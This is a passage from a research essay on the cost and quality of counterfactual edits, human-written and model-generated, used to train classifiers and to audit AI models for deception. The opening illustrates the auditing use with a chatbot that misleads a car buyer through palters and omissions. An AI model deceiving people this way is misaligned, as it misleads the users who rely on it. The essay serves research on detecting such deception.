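Replies can also be fixed or freely written. A fixed reply keeps the wording from revealing the label, but the model might never have said it. A chatbot that knew about the failed inspection might phrase its whole answer differently. *LIBERTy* raises a similar objection to using human edits as a stand-in for real counterfactuals. Free replies show the model's own behaviour, but their wording varies, so it can reveal the label again. One solution is to use free replies to find out when a model deceives, then put the same reply in both versions of the situation when training or testing a probe.

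Agents (models that can take actions) offer better evidence of deception than models that only converse. If the chatbot tells the buyer that the car passed but books it in for another inspection, its action contradicts what it said. An editor could change the inspection record and see whether the booking changes too.

Human editors might help most where no template works. EleutherAI, a research group, notes in a review of a lie-detection contest that many of the lies tested were factual claims that someone could check without understanding the speaker's goals. Palters and omissions can't be checked this way. To turn an honest answer about the brakes into a palter, an editor has to work out what the buyer will assume, keep every sentence true and remove the one detail that would correct the assumption.

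## What human edits cost, and edits written by language models

Writing a convincing palter (a true statement meant to mislead) takes more thought than turning a bad film review into a good one, so edits about deception should cost more than most of the edits researchers have paid for. Language models can write edits very cheaply, but someone still has to check that the edits are right.

### Recorded prices and hours

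Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. In their pilot studies, a film review took about five minutes to revise and an NLI sentence about four. The whole project cost $10,778, or about $0.94 for each of the roughly 11,500 edits in the final data. That average includes the spare revision of each film review, but not the researchers' time, including the four weeks they spent reading the revised reviews.

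Gardner and colleagues report that experts needed 1 to 3 minutes to write each contrast set example for most datasets. That is 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, or about a person-week. Each grammatical parsing example took 15 minutes because the experts also had to annotate the new sentence's structure. They wrote only 150 parsing examples; 1,000 would have taken 250 hours.

Gardner's group considered cheaper ways of doing this. They decided against crowdworkers because it is hard to explain to outsiders which phenomena a dataset should cover, and against automation because a program that can edit a text so that its correct label changes usually has to be able to do the task already. The objection to automation was strong in 2020, but it is much weaker now that language models can do many of these tasks.

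### Is an edit cheaper than a new example?

Money spent on edits can't be spent on new examples. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) studied this trade-off on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Crowdworkers edited each of about 4,000 questions several times, adding or removing up to four terms to flip the answer. Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The resulting set had 17,000 questions.

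Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs $r$ units. A cluster of size $c$ contains one new question and $c-1$ edits of it, so a budget $b$ buys $C$ clusters, where

$$b = (1 + (c-1)r)\,C$$

The table shows what a budget of 1,500 units buys with four questions per cluster.

| Cost of an edit ($r$) | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | about 754 | about 3,000 |
| 0.6 | about 536 | about 2,140 |
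| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |

Without edits, the same money buys 1,500 unrelated questions. RoBERTa performed better when trained on the clusters than on unrelated questions if $r$ was at most 0.6. At $r = 0.33$, training on clusters improved results by about 10% on the BoolQ contrast sets and 5% on questions from another dataset. At $r = 1$, where using clusters provides no extra questions, they did about as well as unrelated questions. Larger clusters provide more questions for the same budget, but the total can never exceed $b/r$, and the edits in a large cluster become very similar.

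The ratio of 0.33 is uncertain because Khashabi and his co-authors paid $0.20 per edited question but didn't know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed a typical price of $0.60. The workers also kept editing until RoBERTa's confidence in its answer was low, and the researchers then trained the same model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from questions chosen to be hard for RoBERTa.

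In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) found that editing existing sentences saved annotators no time over writing new ones. Professional annotators wrote NLI hypotheses under five versions of the task, producing 8,500 examples with each. In the basic version, they typed three sentences into empty boxes. In two other versions, each box already contained a sentence to edit, either the premise or a similar one. The researchers expected this to be faster, but all five versions took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt.

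An edit therefore cost about as much as a new sentence, which puts $r$ close to 1. This is plausible because a ten-word sentence takes seconds to type, and the annotators had to read the premise and think of something to say either way. Editing saves more when a new example would also require a new source text, such as the passage behind a BoolQ question.

Neither version of the editing task made the data more useful for training models on other tasks. But editing a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, whereas the edits by Kaushik's workers strengthened it. One reason for the difference may be that Bowman's annotators received regular feedback that discouraged repeated patterns. Another may be that all three of their sentences started from the same text.

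### An estimate for agent transcripts

Auditors of current AI systems would often need to edit something much longer, such as the transcript of an agent's work, which records what the agent read, wrote and did. A rough estimate is possible under these assumptions:

- Each transcript has 5,000 words, which takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words per minute.
- The editor needs 15 minutes to change one fact or action and every later step that depends on it.
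- Two people check each edit. They read the first edited version of a transcript in full, but need only five minutes each for a further edit of the same transcript.

| Work | First edit (minutes) | Each further edit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Editor reads the transcript | 20 | 0 |
| Editor makes the change | 15 | 15 |
| Two people check it | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

If a tenth of the edits fail the check, 10,000 good ones require about 11,100 attempts. With one edit per transcript, that is about 13,900 hours of work, or $694,000 at $50 an hour. Each good edit costs about $69, more than 70 times Kaushik's average. Making four edits of each transcript halves the total to about $347,000, but the edits cover only a quarter as many situations.

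The total also depends heavily on hourly pay. The version with one edit per transcript would cost about $208,000 at $15 an hour and $1.4 million at $100 an hour, a rate that may be realistic if the editors have to understand computer security. None of these figures includes the cost of writing the instructions or training the staff.

Reading takes 60 of the 75 minutes spent on a first edit. A language model that writes the edit would save the editor's 35 minutes but not the 40 minutes of checking.

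### ChatGPT against human editors

*Polyjuice* (Wu et al., 2021), an early edit generator, uses a language model to rewrite a sentence in a requested way, such as by adding a negation or deleting a phrase. People had to label the output because the model doesn't target a particular label, but this still took about 70% less annotation effort than writing the edits by hand.

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. They trained classifiers on equal-sized sets of original posts and each type of edit, then tested them on posts from several new sources. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, followed by ChatGPT's, while a mixture of human and machine edits was best for sexism. Edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly on both tasks.

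The machine edits' main fault was that they often left the label unchanged. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a sexist generalisation. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per generator for each task. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. The other two generators failed in about 80% of cases on average. Checkers had found 2.3% of the human sexism edits still sexist.

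ChatGPT also changed more of the text. Its sexism edits differed from the originals by 11.6 tokens on average, compared with 2.4 for the human edits. For hate speech, the averages were 14.5 for ChatGPT and 6.7 for humans. ChatGPT changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers."

The human edits had one advantage in this comparison, because earlier projects had checked them and removed the bad ones, whereas Sen and her co-authors assumed that every machine edit had flipped the label. ChatGPT came close to the human editors on hate speech even though about two fifths of its edits probably had the wrong label, and it might have matched them if its labels had been checked. The experiment is therefore at least as clear evidence for having people check edits as for having people write them.

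ChatGPT often refused to write the hateful versions, but in many cases it also fulfilled the same request. The researchers generated several edits of each post and kept one, which gave them usable text for 12,088 of the 12,262 hate speech posts. Developers have changed their models' safety training since then, so the refusal rate could be quite different now.

### Newer generators

Language models' edits change a classifier's prediction more often when the models can revise them after feedback. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, had a language model edit a text and then ran a BERT classifier on the result. If BERT's prediction hadn't changed, the language model received feedback and revised its edit. The process stopped once the prediction changed. The table compares how often Llama 3.3 70B's edits changed BERT's prediction with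 this method and with a simple request for a minimal edit.

| Text edited | Simple request (%) | Retries with written feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4 | 99.6 |
| News articles (change of topic) | 41.6 | 90.0 |
| NLI premises | 40.2 | 56.6 |
| NLI hypotheses | 53.4 | 68.0 |

Retrying made the edited film reviews slightly more similar to the originals, but made the other texts less similar. Similarity fell most for the news articles, from 0.71 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

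These flips are changes in BERT's prediction, which can be wrong. Repeating the edit until the prediction changes may select texts that BERT misclassifies while the correct label stays the same. Such texts would be adversarial examples, not minimal edits in the intended sense. This does little harm when the aim is to explain BERT's behaviour, but it puts wrong labels into training data.

Wang and his co-authors also trained classifiers on the edits, this time using a much smaller generator, OLMo2-7B. The last row of the table gives the best score among nine machine methods on each test, which favors the machine methods in the comparison.

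| Edits added to the originals | Film reviews (%) | Human-edited reviews (%) | NLI pairs (%) | Human-edited NLI hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Human | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Best machine result | 93.1 | 90.9 | 44.1 | 37.6 |

The paper describes the human advantage as marginal, which is true of film reviews but not of NLI, where training on human edits was 14 points ahead on ordinary pairs and 19 on edited ones. The edited tests favour training on human edits, as in earlier experiments, but the ordinary pairs don't have that bias. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to edit logical relations.

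Larger models write more successful edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on classifying a text and then editing it so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also changed more of the words that people had marked as evidence for the label, while the overall size of the edits depended much less on model size. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so they probably fail less often on short texts.

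Machine rewrites have been better training data than human ones in at least one related task. For *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used nine open language models to rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian, and collected 16,000 pairs. Detoxification models did better when trained on these pairs than on an existing human-written dataset, even when the amount of data was limited. This is compatible with Sen's result because the tasks are different. A detoxification model benefits from fluent examples because it has to produce clean, fluent sentences, whereas a classifier has to learn where the boundary between classes lies, and an edit that rewrites the whole sentence gives little information about that boundary.

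### Longer texts

It is harder to reach the target while staying close to the original in a student's essay than in a single sentence. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise students' writing to earn a different score on one criterion. They measured how similar the revisions were to the originals (1 means identical) and how well the intended scores agreed with an automatic marker's scores (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

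| Method, on summaries by school students | Similarity | Agreement with the intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a minimal edit | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Find the words to change, then replace them | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gumbel Machine | 0.39 | 0.67 |

A language model chooses each word partly at random. The new method works out random numbers that would have led the model to write the student's own text, then reuses them with the new target score in the prompt. The model therefore tends to repeat the student's words where the new instruction allows it. Even so, much of the text changed.

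The closest case to agent transcripts is *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, in which Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to put flaws into complete AI research papers. Their program works in stages:

1. The model lists the paper's findings, the conclusions behind each finding and the results behind each conclusion.
2. It breaks one of these links. In one paper, a claim to outperform certain earlier systems became a claim to outperform "all existing models".
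3. It carries the change through the text, captions and tables.
4. A language model judges the edited paper, and the program tries another finding if the edit fails.

The first stage took about five minutes per paper, and each edit took about two more. Three postgraduate researchers then checked a sample and found that 90.2% of its edits damaged the paper's reasoning as intended and 79.4% were minimal. These are good results for such long documents, but the checkers often disagreed about whether an edit had done any damage. Their agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

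Language models may not be able to take over checking such edits. Dycke and Gurevych gave the original and damaged papers to 12 automatic reviewing systems, and none responded significantly more to the flaws than to harmless changes such as British spelling. A model that overlooks a broken argument when reviewing a paper might also overlook it when checking an edit, although checking is easier because the model can compare the two versions and look only at the changes.

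### People who only check or label

If a language model writes the transcript edits in the earlier estimate and two people check each one, the human work falls from 75 to 40 minutes per attempt. If a tenth of the edits fail, each good edit takes 44 minutes of human work instead of 83. At ChatGPT's 42% failure rate on hate speech, a good edit would take 69 minutes of checking, and at a failure rate of about 52% the model would save no time.

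An edit that fails to flip the label can still be useful if the checkers record the correct label, because it can show that a particular change makes no difference. Datasets in which every edit flips the label contain no such examples.

Another option is for people to label only a small share of the edits. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Polyjuice to write 1,000 edits, favouring those for which the existing classifier's predictions were uncertain. People labelled 100 of them. A second classifier, trained on these 100, labelled the other 900. It received the original text and its correct label along with each edit, so it only had to predict whether the edit changed that label.

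The table shows the error rates of a sentiment classifier on reviews from new sources.

| Training data | IMDb (%) | Yelp (%) | Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Edits, mostly assumed to keep the original label | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| Edits, with 10% human labels | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 |

Training on edits with assumed labels made the classifier worse than using no edits at all. With learned labels, results on held-out edits were comparable to those with human labels for all 1,000 edits, and raising the share of human labels above 10% made little difference. But the edits still had to be varied. When Balashankar and colleagues removed all negation edits from the training data of both classifiers, the error rate on negation edits rose from 2.2% to 11.2%.

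At $0.15 per label, labelling the other 900 edits would have cost only $135. The method could save far more on long transcripts. At $50 an hour, having two people check 1,000 edits instead of 10,000 would save about $300,000. However, the study covered sentiment and whether two questions mean the same thing, which people mostly agree on. If 100 labels on harm reflect one group's views, the second classifier will apply those views to the other 900 edits, with no disagreement among raters to reveal the problem.

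People therefore still need to check a random sample, even when machines do the rest. Suppose people check 400 of 10,000 machine-labelled edits and find 5% of the labels wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 3% and 7%. Several hundred of the other 9,600 labels would also be wrong, but the sample doesn't show which ones.

People also have to decide what the edits should vary. Dycke and Gurevych's model could damage a paper's reasoning because the researchers had first defined sound reasoning and chosen which links to break. In an audit for deception, someone would have to decide whether a palter counts as deception and which facts about the speaker's knowledge should change. If an edit depends on facts the model doesn't have, as with the clinicians' corrections of medical notes, a person or a reliable record has to supply them.

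### Do machines copy human habits?

*AutoCAD* (2022) explains that Polyjuice's developers trained it on existing pairs of originals and edits from several datasets, so any kind of edit favoured in those pairs could reappear in its output.

ChatGPT had no such special training in Sen's study, but like the crowdworkers, it tended to make sexist posts harmless by deleting gendered words. This kind of construct-driven edit made classifiers more likely to flag harmless posts about women. Replacing the crowdworkers with ChatGPT would therefore make such data cheaper without removing this bias.

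Asking a model to work more like a person may not help either. When Kalyvas's group told models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked, but they changed the model's own answer less often. More human-like edits are therefore not necessarily a better guide to what the model relies on.

Edits by language models also have patterns, such as ChatGPT's tendency to rewrite most of a sentence, and a classifier could learn to recognise these just as it can recognise human edits. Mixing human and machine edits might weaken patterns that the two don't share, which may be why the mixture worked best for sexism, but it can't weaken shared ones, such as deleting gendered words. Someone still has to count words and types of edit across the whole dataset to find those.
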